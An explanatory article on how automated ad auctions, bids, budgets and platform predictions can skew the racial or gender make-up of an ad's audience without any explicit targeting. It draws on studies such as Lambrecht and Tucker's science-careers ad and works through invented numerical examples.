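# How advertisers' bids can produce racially skewed audiences without racial targeting

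## How an automated auction decides who sees an ad

Online platforms such as Facebook, Google and LinkedIn sell advertising through automated auctions. Whenever a person opens an app or page that has room for an ad, software compares the ads from advertisers who want to reach that person and picks one. An advertiser can reach a mostly white or mostly Black audience without mentioning race. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) showed that job and housing ads on Facebook with identical targeting reached audiences that differed sharply by race and gender. US law prohibits racial discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit, so lawyers and regulators have taken an interest as well as computer scientists.

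Facebook gives advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. This is partly why much of the experimental work on bids and budgets measures gender instead.

### From set-up to screen

Suppose a hospital wants to hire nursing assistants and advertises on Facebook. It first creates the ad, with a headline, some text, a picture and a link to the application form. It then chooses who may see the ad, perhaps all adults within fifty miles. This choice is called targeting. Advertisers can target people by ready-made attributes, of which Ali and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,000. They can also upload a list of names, addresses or phone numbers for Facebook to match with accounts.

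The hospital also picks an objective, which is the result it wants the platform to maximise, such as views, clicks or sign-ups. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, Facebook's parent company uses this objective to decide which people get the ad, so an advertiser who asks for app installations gets an audience of people likely to install the app. Finally, the hospital sets a daily or total budget and, if it likes, a limit on single bids.

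Once Facebook has approved the ad, an automated process called ad delivery decides who in the hospital's target audience actually sees it. When a woman in that audience opens the app and there is room in her feed for an ad, many other advertisers are also targeting audiences that include her. Iron Tribe Fitness (2025), a gym that is suing Meta over its prices, says there are tens of thousands of candidate ads for any one user. Facebook may pass over an advertiser whose ad she has just seen. It holds an auction among the rest and shows her the winning ad. When someone else opens the app, the process runs again with different competitors.

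### One auction, worked through

The highest bid does not necessarily win. Meta ranks the ads by a score called total value, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give this formula:

**Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Ad quality is a score for the ad's content. Multiplying a bid per click by the chance of a click gives the payment Meta can expect from showing the ad once, which lets it compare bids for clicks with bids for views.

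In an invented example, the hospital bids $1.00 per click, and Meta estimates a 2% chance that the woman will click on the hospital's ad. A shoe shop bids $1.50 per click, but Meta estimates only a 1% chance that she will click on the shop's ad. Both ads have a quality score worth 0.4 cents.

- Hospital: $1.00 × 0.02 + $0.004 = $0.024
- Shoe shop: $1.50 × 0.01 + $0.004 = $0.019

The hospital wins with a bid a third lower than the shop's. The shop's offer, worth 1.9 cents, is the rival bid, which is the highest competing offer the hospital has to beat for this one chance to show this person an ad.

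Google uses a comparable rule in Ad Manager, its system for selling ad space on other companies' websites and apps. The probability in this rule is the chance that an ad will load and count as a billable view. In an example from Google's *Auction model*, a $5 bid with a 50% chance of a billable view beats a $10 bid with a 10% chance, because the expected values are $2.50 and $1.

Facebook has changed how it describes the terms in its auction score over the years. In the wording that Ali and colleagues quoted in 2019, the estimated action rate reflected how users in general respond to an ad, and the prediction about the individual was part of a term for quality and relevance. Under either description, the score includes a prediction about the individual, which can put a lower bid ahead of a higher one.

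### Who sets the bid

The hospital in the example bid $1.00 per click, but in practice it would probably never learn its bid. Imana and colleagues explain in their 2025 evaluation that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula, including the bid, and that Meta does not tell advertisers what it bid for each user or what each user cost.

Advertisers usually use automated bidding, in which they set a budget and an objective and the platform sets each bid. Meta's *Bid Strategy* describes several versions. In the simplest, Meta looks for the cheapest results available and raises its bids as needed. Costs can climb as the campaign uses up the cheapest opportunities, or as the advertiser increases the budget. An advertiser who wants more control can set a bid cap, which no bid may exceed, or a cost cap, a target for the average cost per result that Meta tries to meet but does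 not guarantee. With either cap, part of the budget may go unspent.

Meta also spreads the hospital's spending over the day. Under the standard setting described in Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, the ad enters every relevant auction, but Meta adjusts the bid to make the budget last. If the ad starts at 6 p.m., Meta tries to spend only a quarter of the daily budget before midnight. An advertiser with a flash sale can switch this off. The ad then enters every auction at its full maximum bid, and the budget may run out well before evening.

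A bid on Facebook only loosely reflects what the advertiser thinks a viewer is worth. It also depends on the advertiser's budget and how long that budget has to last. Ali and colleagues found that changing the daily budget alone changed the mix of men and women who saw an ad, though this result does not cover race.

### What the winner pays

The textbook model is the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the amount of the highest losing offer. The shop's offer was worth 1.9 cents. The hospital's quality score already supplies 0.4 cents of that, so the hospital has to pay 1.5 cents to match it. At a 2% chance of a click, that comes to 75 cents per click. Advertisers usually quote prices as CPM, the cost of 1,000 impressions, or showings of an ad. At 1.5 cents per impression, the CPM is $15.

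Real platforms follow the model to varying degrees. According to PPC Land's *second price*, a 2026 trade-press overview, Google Search still charges an advertiser the minimum needed to beat the next competitor down, and the ads in ChatGPT use a second-price rule weighted by relevance. Most open-market display advertising, the banners and videos on ordinary websites, moved in 2018 and 2019 to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. In Google's Ad Manager example, the $5 bidder pays $5. According to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, an ad bought through Google Ads may go through two auctions, because Google first ranks its own customers' ads by campaign targets, budget and quality to choose which to submit.

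Amazon and Meta are both in court over the matter. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in 2026, alleging a hidden surcharge in auctions that Amazon had described as second-price. The Alaska Department of Law quotes an Amazon executive as saying that Amazon calculated a "proxy 2nd price" itself. Amazon replies that no advertiser ever pays more than its bid, which would also be true of a first-price auction.

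Iron Tribe Fitness alleges in its complaint against Meta that a coding error in 2013 made Facebook charge auction winners a blend of their own bid and the runner-up's for more than four years. In May 2026, a federal judge declined to dismiss the case because Facebook's statements about charging the "minimum amount" were ambiguous, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Claims It Overcharged Advertisers*. Meta's current documentation puts the actual cost of a result "usually around or less than" the advertiser's bid, which is consistent with a second-price rule but doesn't prove that Meta uses one.

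The second-price model is still a reasonable guide to who sees an ad, because the ranking determines the winner. The payment rule affects how fast the winner spends its budget and how much advertisers bid, since in a first-price auction they tend to bid less than the ad slot is worth to them. Under either rule, it costs more to reach a person whom other advertisers badly want.

### Skew, and the choice of baseline

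Skew is the gap between a group's share of the people shown an ad and its share of a baseline population. Both the audience and the baseline need to be defined carefully.

An ad's reach is the set of people who see it, while its impressions are the times it is shown, including repeat showings to the same person. If 600 white people see the hospital's ad once each and 200 Black people see it three times each, the impressions split evenly, 600 to each group, but three quarters of the people reached are white. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice on terms that count impressions. Imana and colleagues object that a platform could satisfy such terms by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users.

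The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Say the hospital uploads a list of 10,000 people who once asked about jobs there, half of whom are Black. Some have no Facebook account, and others do not open the app that week. Of those who open it, 40% are Black. In the surrounding county, 30% of adults are Black. If the ad reaches 1,000 people and 400 of them are Black, Black people are under-represented by ten percentage points relative to the full list and over-represented by ten points relative to the county. Relative to the list members who used the app that week, there is no skew.

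The right baseline depends on the question. The county's population is the baseline for asking whether local people have an equal chance to hear of the job. The people active on the platform are a better baseline for asking what the platform did after the advertiser had finished, because a platform cannot show an ad to somebody who never logs in. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) used a version of this second baseline to study gender skew: the targeted people who were qualified for the job and online while the ads ran. Outsiders cannot observe that group, so they ran two ads for similar jobs at the same time, to the same audience, and compared the ads with each other. The usable part of an uploaded list can be much smaller than the list itself; LinkedIn matched only about 12% of the names the researchers uploaded.

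Meta uses another baseline in the system that now adjusts the audiences of housing, job and credit ads. This baseline includes everyone who fits the targeting and has seen any ad in the past thirty days, with each person weighted by the number of ads they saw. If two groups are equal in size but one sees twice as many ads, that group makes up two thirds of the baseline. An ad could therefore match the baseline and still be skewed relative to the number of people in each group.

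### What US advertisers can no longer target

Advertisers could once exclude people more directly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook responded by banning some targeting attributes, and it added restrictions in 2019 to settle several lawsuits. Ali and colleagues report that advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target by age, gender or ZIP code, or by more detailed attributes that appeared to relate to legally protected groups. By early 2021 LinkedIn also restricted age and gender targeting for job ads, and Google had announced similar limits, according to the 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues. Meta also looks for housing, job and credit ads that advertisers have not declared as such, and refuses to run them without the declaration.

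These limits reduce the targeting options the hospital has when it sets up its ad, but they don't change the auction. Meta still predicts who will click. Because the shoe shop isn't advertising a home, job or loan, it can still target by age, gender and ZIP code, and its bids still affect which people the hospital can afford to reach.

Broad targeting leaves more for the delivery system to decide. Ali and colleagues gave most of their test ads a budget of $20 a day and aimed many of them at lists on which Facebook had matched about 220,000 people. At $15 per thousand impressions, $20 buys about 1,300 impressions. Fewer than 1% of the people on such a list would see the ad, and the advertiser can't choose which of them do.

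### Where skew can enter

The hospital won the auction to show the woman an ad, with 2.4 cents to the shoe shop's 1.9. A change in any one of several numbers would have reversed the result.

| What changes | Hospital's total value | Shoe shop's total value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 cents | 1.9 cents | Hospital |
| The shop bids $2.50 per click for her, up from $1.50 | 2.4 cents | 2.9 cents | Shoe shop |
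| The hospital has a smaller budget, and automated bidding offers $0.70 per click, down from $1.00 | 1.8 cents | 1.9 cents | Shoe shop |
| Meta puts her chance of clicking on the hospital's ad at 1%, down from 2% | 1.4 cents | 1.9 cents | Shoe shop |

The ad's audience becomes racially skewed when the hospital's win rate, the share of auctions for a group's attention that it wins, is lower for one racial group than for others. This can happen if other advertisers pay more to reach some groups. The hospital's own settings, such as a low bid, can also cause skew, but only when one group costs more to reach than another. Meta's predictions can cause it too, if Meta expects one group to respond less to the ad. The hospital's campaign report does not include bids, predictions or race, so the hospital cannot use it to tell these causes apart.

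## The case that rival advertisers' bids cause the skew

Suppose the hospital values every potential nursing assistant equally and bids the same amount to reach each of them. Its audience can still be mostly white or mostly Black, because other advertisers bid more to reach some of those people than others.

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues call this a competitive spillover in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024). They illustrate it with two advertisers, one targeting men and women and the other only women. The two compete for women but not for men, so women cost more to reach. If the first advertiser bids the same for everyone, it loses more of its auctions for women and ends up showing its ad mostly to men. The same argument applies to race. A difference in what rivals pay to reach each racial group is enough to skew an ad's audience, even if nobody is prejudiced and the platform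 doesn't predict who will respond.

### Two districts, one bid

In an invented example, the hospital advertises in two districts, each with 1,000 impressions for sale on a given day. Black viewers account for 80% of the impressions in District A and 20% in District B. An advertiser who bought all 2,000 would have a half-Black audience, so the baseline is 50%. Within each district, an impression costs the same whatever the viewer's race. Meta expects all viewers to be equally likely to respond to the ad, so only the bids can skew the audience.

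Rival bids are spread evenly from $0 to $10 CPM in District A and from $0 to $20 CPM in District B. The hospital bids $8 CPM, or 0.8 cents per impression, in both districts. Its bid beats 80% of rival bids in A but only 40% in B.

| | District A | District B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions on offer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hospital's win rate | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Impressions won | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
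| Of these, Black viewers | 640 | 80 | 720 |
| Average price paid (CPM) | $4 | $4 | $4 |

Black viewers make up 720 of the 1,200 impressions, or 60%, which is ten percentage points above the baseline.

The last row of the table shows the hospital paying the same average price in both districts, even though rival bids in B are on average twice as high. Under the second-price rule, the hospital pays the rival bid it beat. In both districts the bids it beat range evenly from $0 to $8, so it pays $4 on average in each. (Under a first-price rule it would pay $8 in each.) The extra competition in B makes the hospital lose more auctions, but the average price includes only the auctions it won. Someone who looked only at prices would therefore wrongly conclude that the two districts were equally competitive.

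The example assumes that rivals pay more in the district with fewer Black residents. If the prices were reversed, the hospital would win 400 impressions in A and 800 in B, and its audience would be 40% Black. So the mechanism alone does not determine which group will miss out. That depends on what rivals pay to reach each racial group, which is much harder to observe than what they pay to reach men and women.

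### Why cost-saving software settles on one bid

The hospital chose to bid $8 everywhere. Automated bidding would set the same bid if the hospital asked for as many impressions as its budget could buy.

If a spending plan buys an impression for 1 cent and skips another that costs half a cent, the hospital can swap one for the other and spend the half cent it saves on more impressions. It loses nothing by swapping, because it values the two viewers equally. The same swap improves any plan that skips a cheaper impression and buys a more expensive one, so the best plan buys the cheapest impressions first and works upwards until the money runs out. The price of the last impression bought is the cut-off. In a second-price auction, the hospital wins everything below the cut-off and nothing above it by bidding the cut-off for every impression.

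A bid of *b* dollars CPM, up to $10, wins 100*b* impressions in district A and 50*b* in district B, at an average CPM of *b*/2. The total cost is 150*b* × (*b*/2) ÷ 1,000, or 0.075*b*² dollars. With a budget of $4.80, the cut-off is therefore $8. Software with that budget would make the same bid as the hospital and deliver the same 60% Black audience.

Livni Navon, Peale and colleagues (2023), in *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns*, prove a general version of this. For an advertiser with a fixed budget and no requirement about the make-up of its audience, the most it should pay for any person is:

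**Cut-off price = value of that person ÷ α**

α is the extra value that one more dollar of budget would buy, and it is a single number for the whole campaign. If the advertiser values everyone equally, the cut-off is the same for everyone. In the example, one more dollar would buy about 125 impressions at $8 CPM, so the hospital bids 1/125 of a dollar, or 0.8 cents, per impression. The proof treats prices as known in advance, whereas real bidding software has to estimate them during the campaign. If the advertiser pays per click, it bids the same amount per click for everyone, which amounts to a lower bid per impression for people the platform predicts are unlikely to click.

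The calculation doesn't use race or even district. The software compares prices one auction at a time, and the racial pattern follows from those prices, so deleting race from its data would change nothing. Meta has said that it removes inputs that reveal protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the US and Canada. Yet in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), Meta acknowledges that "competitive dynamics" could still affect who sees an ad when both the targeting and the model's inputs look neutral.

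Software that maximises impressions can skew an audience for only a small gain. With the same $4.80, the hospital could have bought a balanced audience by bidding about $5.66 in District A and $11.31 in District B. It would have won about 566 impressions in each district, or 1,131 in total. The common bid won 1,200, which is 6% more.

So the hospital has to choose between two kinds of equal treatment. Livni Navon and colleagues call them bid parity, where the advertiser bids the same for each group, and outcome parity, where each group gets its proportional share of the ads. When rivals bid unequally, an advertiser who insists on bid parity will usually not achieve outcome parity.

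### How fair advertisers can add up to an unfair result

Computer scientists call this a composition problem, meaning that components that are fair on their own can form an unfair system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved a general result about it in *Fairness Under Composition*. Their standard is individual fairness, which says that two people who are alike in the respects that matter for a task should have similar chances of a given outcome. Two equally qualified people, for example, should be about equally likely to see a job ad. For a household-goods ad, the relevant trait is interest in buying.

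In a hypothetical example, two women, Dana and Ruth, are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids on each of them half of the time. A household-goods company bids on Dana 60% of the time, because she is furnishing a flat, and on Ruth 20% of the time. It outbids the employer whenever both take part. Each advertiser is fair by the standard that suits its own product. But Dana sees the job ad only when the household-goods company doesn't bid and the employer does, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. For Ruth the probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so she is twice as likely to see the ad.

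In general, if the employer bids on each woman with probability *q*, and the other company bids on them with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, their chances of seeing the job ad differ by *q*(*p*₂ − *p*₁). If *q* is above zero, the gap disappears only when the other company is equally likely to bid on each woman, and it has no reason to bid that way.

This version of the argument assumes that ads for household goods always win. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the problem remains without that assumption. Whatever rule a platform uses to choose between competing ads, even a random one, there are advertisers who are fair separately but unfair together. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are, and because it concerns pairs of individuals, it doesn't measure differences by race or gender.

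For rival bids to skew an ad's audience by race, the trait the high bidders are looking for has to be more common in one racial group than in another. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, give the example of companies that sell children's products. These companies bid heavily for parents, so a software engineer with children may see far fewer job ads than an equally qualified colleague without any. If parents of young children were more common in one racial group in a city than in another, the same bids would skew job ads by race, though nobody had bid on race. Employers would struggle to correct for this, because whether an applicant has children is a sensitive matter in hiring.

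Chawla and colleagues also give a reason not to treat every spillover as an injustice. Suppose Bob and Alice are equally qualified for a credit card, but Bob is also looking for daycare. Daycare ads take up some of Bob's slots, so he sees fewer credit card ads than Alice does. A rule that equalised the number of ads in each category would either take away daycare ads that Bob wants or withhold credit offers from Alice. An objection, for jobs and housing, is that people who never see an ad can't know what they have missed.

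The rule that the top score wins can make the skew worse, because even a tiny lead wins the ad slot. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, describe two job-seekers with similar qualifications and different ethnic backgrounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employer bids $5.05 for Alice and $5.00 for Bob, while a second bids $5.00 for Alice and $5.05 for Bob. Each employer's bids differ by only 1%, but Alice sees only the first job and Bob only the second. If the second job is better, Alice loses out. In auction data from Yahoo, Chawla and Jagadeesan found that users whom advertisers valued almost equally could still receive very different mixes of ads. They matched users by the bids they attracted, so this result isn't about race or gender either.

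The amount of skew therefore depends on how tightly rival bids cluster, as well as on the average difference between districts. In the earlier example, rival bids were twice as high in B as in A, but they were widely spread, and the audience moved only from 50% to 60% Black. Suppose instead that every rival bid is $7.90 in A and $8.10 in B. The hospital's $8 bid then wins all of A and none of B, and the audience is 80% Black. The 20-cent gap shifts the audience by 30 percentage points, three times as much as the doubling of bids did.

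### The science-careers ad

The main field study behind the competition argument is Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), which measured gender, not race. In 2016 they worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) to advertise it on Facebook in 191 countries. The ad showed a picture with the words "Information about STEM careers". They ran a separate campaign in each country, using the same ad and targeting men and women aged 18 or over every time.

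The website at first offered up to 20 cents per click in every country. It paused a campaign at the end of the day once more than 5,000 people had seen the ad. In 29 countries, mostly rich ones such as Switzerland, the campaign had not reached 5,000 people after a week, so the website raised its offer, to 60 cents at most. The maximum was the same for men and women within each country, so the test is a close real-world match for the hospital's common bid.

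Facebook showed the ad 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Men received more impressions in every age group, and the gap was widest from ages 25 to 54. The last column of the table comes from separate price data that Lambrecht and Tucker collected to explain the gap.

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Women's shortfall | Click rate, men | Click rate, women | Extra suggested bid for women |
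|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 13% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 1 cent |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 25% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 12 cents |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 31% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 27% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 3 cents |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 16% | 0.15% | 0.21% | 8 cents* |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 20% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 8 cents* |

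*One estimate covers everyone aged 55 and over.

Women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did, so counting impressions probably understates the gap in reach. This may partly explain why *Algorithm-Based Advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2021), a summary for marketers, puts the shortfall for women aged 25 to 34 at 40%, compared with 25% in the table.

#### The explanations they ruled out

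Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men, at an average rate of 0.167% against 0.131%. In a separate survey of 152 Americans, men and women rated themselves about equally likely to click. Both results are evidence against the explanation that Facebook showed the ad to fewer women because women were less interested in it.

The click rates are limited evidence because they describe only the women who saw the ad. With one maximum bid per click, an ad can overcome a higher rival bid only if Facebook expects the viewer to be unusually likely to click. If competition for women was heavier, the women who saw the ad would have been selected more strictly for their likelihood of clicking than the men were, which by itself would make their click rate higher. The pattern therefore fits the competition explanation well, but it would also appear if Facebook had underestimated how many women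 would click and so had shown the ad only to the likeliest of them. It does count against the idea that Facebook correctly predicted a lack of interest among women.

Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook was trying to get equal numbers of clicks from men and women, and needed fewer impressions to get them from women. The totals were very close, at 3,570 clicks from men and 3,507 from women. But clicks varied a great deal between age groups, and they knew of no evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

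Most of the cited figures suggest that the skew wasn't caused by a shortage of women to show the ad to. Women made up 54% of Facebook's users in the US and 59% of its active users worldwide, and they posted and commented more than men. In the US, Facebook also offered advertisers an audience of 33 million women interested in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

However, they report that women held only 44% of Facebook profiles worldwide, which matches women's share of the ad's impressions, so there is no skew when measured against profiles. Active users are the better baseline, but worldwide totals of profiles or active users are only a rough guide because the test gave small countries nearly as much weight as large ones. A count of active men and women in each country would settle the point better.

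A third explanation is that Facebook's software had learned from local prejudice to show career ads to fewer women in countries where few women had careers. If so, the gap should have been larger in less equal countries. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries by women's participation in the labour force, girls' primary and secondary schooling, a World Bank index of gender equality, and national income. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap in reach. When they used impressions instead, two of the measures did. The gap was larger where more women worked and smaller where more girls attended secondary school. Data were missing for many countries, and only 42 had a score on the equality index, so they could have missed a modest effect.

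#### The evidence on price

The remaining explanation was competition. The prices that the website paid don't rule it out, even though a click cost almost the same on average for men (12.086 cents) and women (12.087 cents). The hospital likewise paid $4 in both districts. The website had set one maximum for everyone, so it may have lost more of the auctions for women. Women also clicked more often, so the same price per click meant a higher price per impression, roughly 20 cents per thousand for women and 16 cents for men.

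To measure the competition, Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers who wanted a good chance of reaching each age group and gender in each country. These bids averaged 45 cents per click and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44, who also saw the ad much less than men did. In other age groups, the premium tracked the shortfall less closely. Women aged 45 to 54 had almost as large a shortfall but a premium of only 3 cents, though the estimates for single age groups are imprecise.

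To explain why other advertisers would pay more to reach women, Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that US consumers spend each year. They also obtained data from an online retailer of goods such as picture frames and coat racks, which had run identical ads aimed separately at men and women. Among people who clicked, women were more likely to put something in their basket, and the difference was largest among the young. A retailer like this has good reason to pay extra to reach women, though the data cover only one retailer.

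This also undercuts the economist Gary Becker's argument that competition should reduce discrimination. He reasoned that an employer willing to hire workers whom others shun can hire them for lower wages, and so gains an advantage over bigoted rivals. In the ad auction, however, the group that misses out costs more to reach. An employer who makes a point of reaching women has to pay more than one who doesn't, so market pressure discourages employers from trying.

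#### Other platforms

Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the test on a small scale in the US, and each time men saw the ad more often.

On Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites, the researchers bid 50 cents per click and spent $181. Men received 38,000 impressions and women 26,817. Women clicked on 1.71% of their impressions and men on 0.97%. Each click cost about the same, so showing the ad to a woman cost nearly twice as much as showing it to a man. This is the result that fits the competition account best.

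On Instagram, men received 9,595 impressions and women 1,560. A click from a woman cost $1.74 and a click from a man $0.95. But here women clicked less than half as often as men, so Instagram's predictions of who would click may have contributed to the imbalance, as Lambrecht and Tucker recognise.

The Twitter figures fit the theory less well. Women received 52,363 impressions for $31.00 and men 66,243 for $46.84, so women were cheaper to reach, at 59 cents per thousand impressions against 71 cents for men. This doesn't refute the theory, since average prices may not reflect lost auctions, but it doesn't support it either.

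### Did competition cause the gap?

Facebook accepted that rival advertisers' bids might have caused the skew. Rob Goldman, then its vice president of ads, gave a statement for Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. He said that a campaign's audience could lean male or female for several reasons, including "the demand from other advertisers to reach the same audience" and users' own reactions to the ad. The explanation suited Facebook because it places the cause in the market rather than in Facebook's software, although that software predicts users' reactions.

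The main objection to the study is that Lambrecht and Tucker never varied rivals' bids. They found a gap in who saw the ad, found that Facebook recommended higher bids for women, and ruled out some other explanations. A direct test would change only what rivals bid for women and see whether the ad's audience changed. An outsider with a small budget can hardly do that on Facebook. *Algorithmic Bias?* states flatly in its abstract that the gap arose because young women are expensive to reach, but its limitations section calls the evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive".

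The recommended bids are also an imperfect measure of competition, because they are prices per click. Suppose rivals offer $10 CPM, or 1 cent per impression, for both men and women, but Facebook expects 2% of men to click and only 1% of women. To match the rivals, an advertiser has to bid 50 cents per click for men and $1 for women. The recommended bid for women would be twice as high even though competition for them was no greater. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see how Facebook calculated its recommendations, so they could not separate the effect of competition from that of expected click rates.

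In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. They too measured gender, using the labels that Google infers. In early 2025 they ran separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets. Showing the ads to women cost more per thousand impressions, so men still received 52% to 53% of the impressions.

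Corpus and Koenecke list competition as one of three core causes of skew, alongside the platform's predictions and real differences in how often groups respond, but say they could not isolate the cause in their own data. The agency's original campaigns, which had no gender targeting, give some reason to doubt that competition was the only cause. Two of them ran side by side in 2024 with the same ads, search terms and daily budgets. In one, the agency asked Google to maximise clicks, and 55% of impressions went to men. In the other, it asked for visitors who went on to use its website, and 49% of impressions went to men. Both campaigns competed for the same searches at the same time, so rival bids alone cannot explain the difference.

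## How an advertiser's own budget and bidding settings shift the audience

In the two-district example, the hospital's audience was 60% Black partly because rivals paid more in District B and partly because the hospital bid only $8 CPM. A $20 bid would have won every impression in both districts, making the audience half Black despite the difference in rival bids. If one group costs more to reach, a small budget can also leave out more of that group, though few advertisers think of a budget as a decision about race or gender. Other settings that look just as neutral can have similar effects. Corpus and Koenecke's checklist for advertisers includes several of these, such as the goal of automated bidding and the most an advertiser will pay per result.

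### Budget

If the hospital raises its bid from $8 to $16, it wins all 1,000 impressions in District A and 800 in District B. The Black share of its audience falls from 60% to 53.3%, and its spending rises from $4.80 to $11.40. Automated bidding would produce the same audience if the hospital set a budget of $11.40 and asked for as many impressions as possible.

| Bid (CPM) | Won in A | Won in B | Spending | Black share of impressions |
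|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 400 | 200 | $1.20 | 60% |
| $8 | 800 | 400 | $4.80 | 60% |
| $10 | 1,000 | 500 | $7.50 | 60% |
| $16 | 1,000 | 800 | $11.40 | 53.3% |
| $20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $15.00 | 50% |

A more balanced audience costs the hospital more per impression. Going from $8 to $16 adds 600 impressions at an average CPM of $11, nearly three times the rate it paid for the first 1,200.

A bigger budget doesn't always reduce the skew. With any budget up to $7.50, the hospital wins twice as many impressions in A as in B, so the Black share stays at 60%. In a different market, a bigger budget could even create a skew. Suppose half the rival bids in B were spread evenly from $0 to $5 and the other half were all $20. A $5 bid would win 500 impressions in each district, and the audience would be half Black. A $10 bid would win 1,000 in A but still only 500 in B, and the audience would be 60%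 Black. Whether a bigger budget helps therefore depends on how rival bids are spread, which advertisers can't see.

In 2019, Ali and colleagues tested how an ad's budget affects who sees it on Facebook. They ran identical ads with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, and measured the share of men among the people reached. At $15 per thousand impressions, a $1 budget buys fewer than 70 impressions, so they ran several copies of the ad at each budget level. They ran the experiment twice, once targeting all US users and once targeting lists of random phone numbers.

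The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 for all US users and −0.73 for the phone-number lists. A correlation of −1 would mean the share of men fell in a straight line as the budget rose. Ali and colleagues suggest the pattern was stronger for all US users because Facebook had more people to choose from.

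The ads ran at the same time, so day-to-day changes in rivals' bids can't explain the result. It fits the theory that women cost more to reach, since an advertiser with little to spend would then reach mostly men. But a $50 ad also gets many more views and clicks than a $1 ad, and Facebook's software may use them to improve its predictions of who will respond. If women clicked more often, as they did on the science-careers ad, a bigger budget could have shifted the audience towards women even if men and women cost the same to reach. Ali and colleagues attribute the result to the market, which is probably most of the explanation, but they could not observe the bids.

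The budget experiment measured gender but not race. In their experiments on ad content, Ali and colleagues estimated viewers' race from the region where Facebook showed the ad. But they kept the budget the same in those experiments, so the results don't show how budget affects the racial mix. A similar effect is likely wherever one racial group costs more to reach than another, but its size and direction would depend on local prices.

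The timing of spending could also affect who sees an ad, because different groups may use Facebook at different hours. Ali and colleagues ran competing versions of an ad simultaneously for this reason. An advertiser who switches off Meta's pacing and spends the day's budget by noon reaches only people online that morning.

### Bid caps and cost caps

A bid cap can cancel the effect of a larger budget. If the hospital raises its budget to $11.40 but sets a bid cap of $8 CPM, it leaves $6.60 unspent and wins the same 1,200 impressions as before, with an audience that is still 60% Black.

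A cost cap is less restrictive than a bid cap because it limits the average price paid, not each bid. When the hospital bids $16 in both districts, it pays an average CPM of $6.33, so a cost cap of $6.33 would allow those bids and the audience would be 53.3% Black. A bid cap of $6.33 would shut the hospital out of more than two thirds of the auctions in District B, and the audience would be 60% Black, nearly seven percentage points higher.

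Sometimes a platform imposes the limit, as Google does by giving nonprofits advertising grants on condition that they bid no more than $2 per click. Corpus and Koenecke argue that this could skew charities' ads away from people who cost more to reach, and they want platforms to drop such limits. They did not test whether the grants have this effect, and their argument concerns a price difference between women and men.

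A low maximum bid may also have contributed to the shortage of women in Lambrecht and Tucker's science-careers campaign. In most countries, the advertiser offered less than half of the average bid that Facebook recommended. Competing advertisers may have made women more expensive to reach, but the campaign would have won more of the auctions to show them ads if it had bid more.

### Objective

If the hospital asks for clicks or job applications instead of views, the bidding software offers more for people who are likely to click or apply. Suppose that 1% of viewers in District A click on the hospital's ad and 0.2% apply for the job. In District B, 2% click but only 0.1% apply, because many people there are only curious. If the platform predicts these rates correctly, the hospital would get a different audience for each of the three goals (views, clicks and applications), even with the same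 $4.80 budget and the same rivals.

| Objective | Bid in A (CPM) | Bid in B (CPM) | Won in A | Won in B | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | $8.00 | $8.00 | 800 | 400 | 60% |
| Clicks | $5.66 | $11.31 | 566 | 566 | 50% |
| Applications | $9.24 | $4.62 | 924 | 231 | 68% |

The hospital's choice of goal determines which of the platform's predictions affects who sees the ad. If the hospital asks for clicks, the audience happens to be balanced, because people in District B are twice as likely to click and cost twice as much to reach. If it asks for applications, the audience is more skewed than if it asks for views.

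The state agency's two Google Search campaigns in 2024 are a real example, though they concern gender rather than race. The campaigns each had an average budget of $65 a day and differed only in their objective. One aimed for clicks and the other for conversions, which the agency defined as a second click on particular links within its website.

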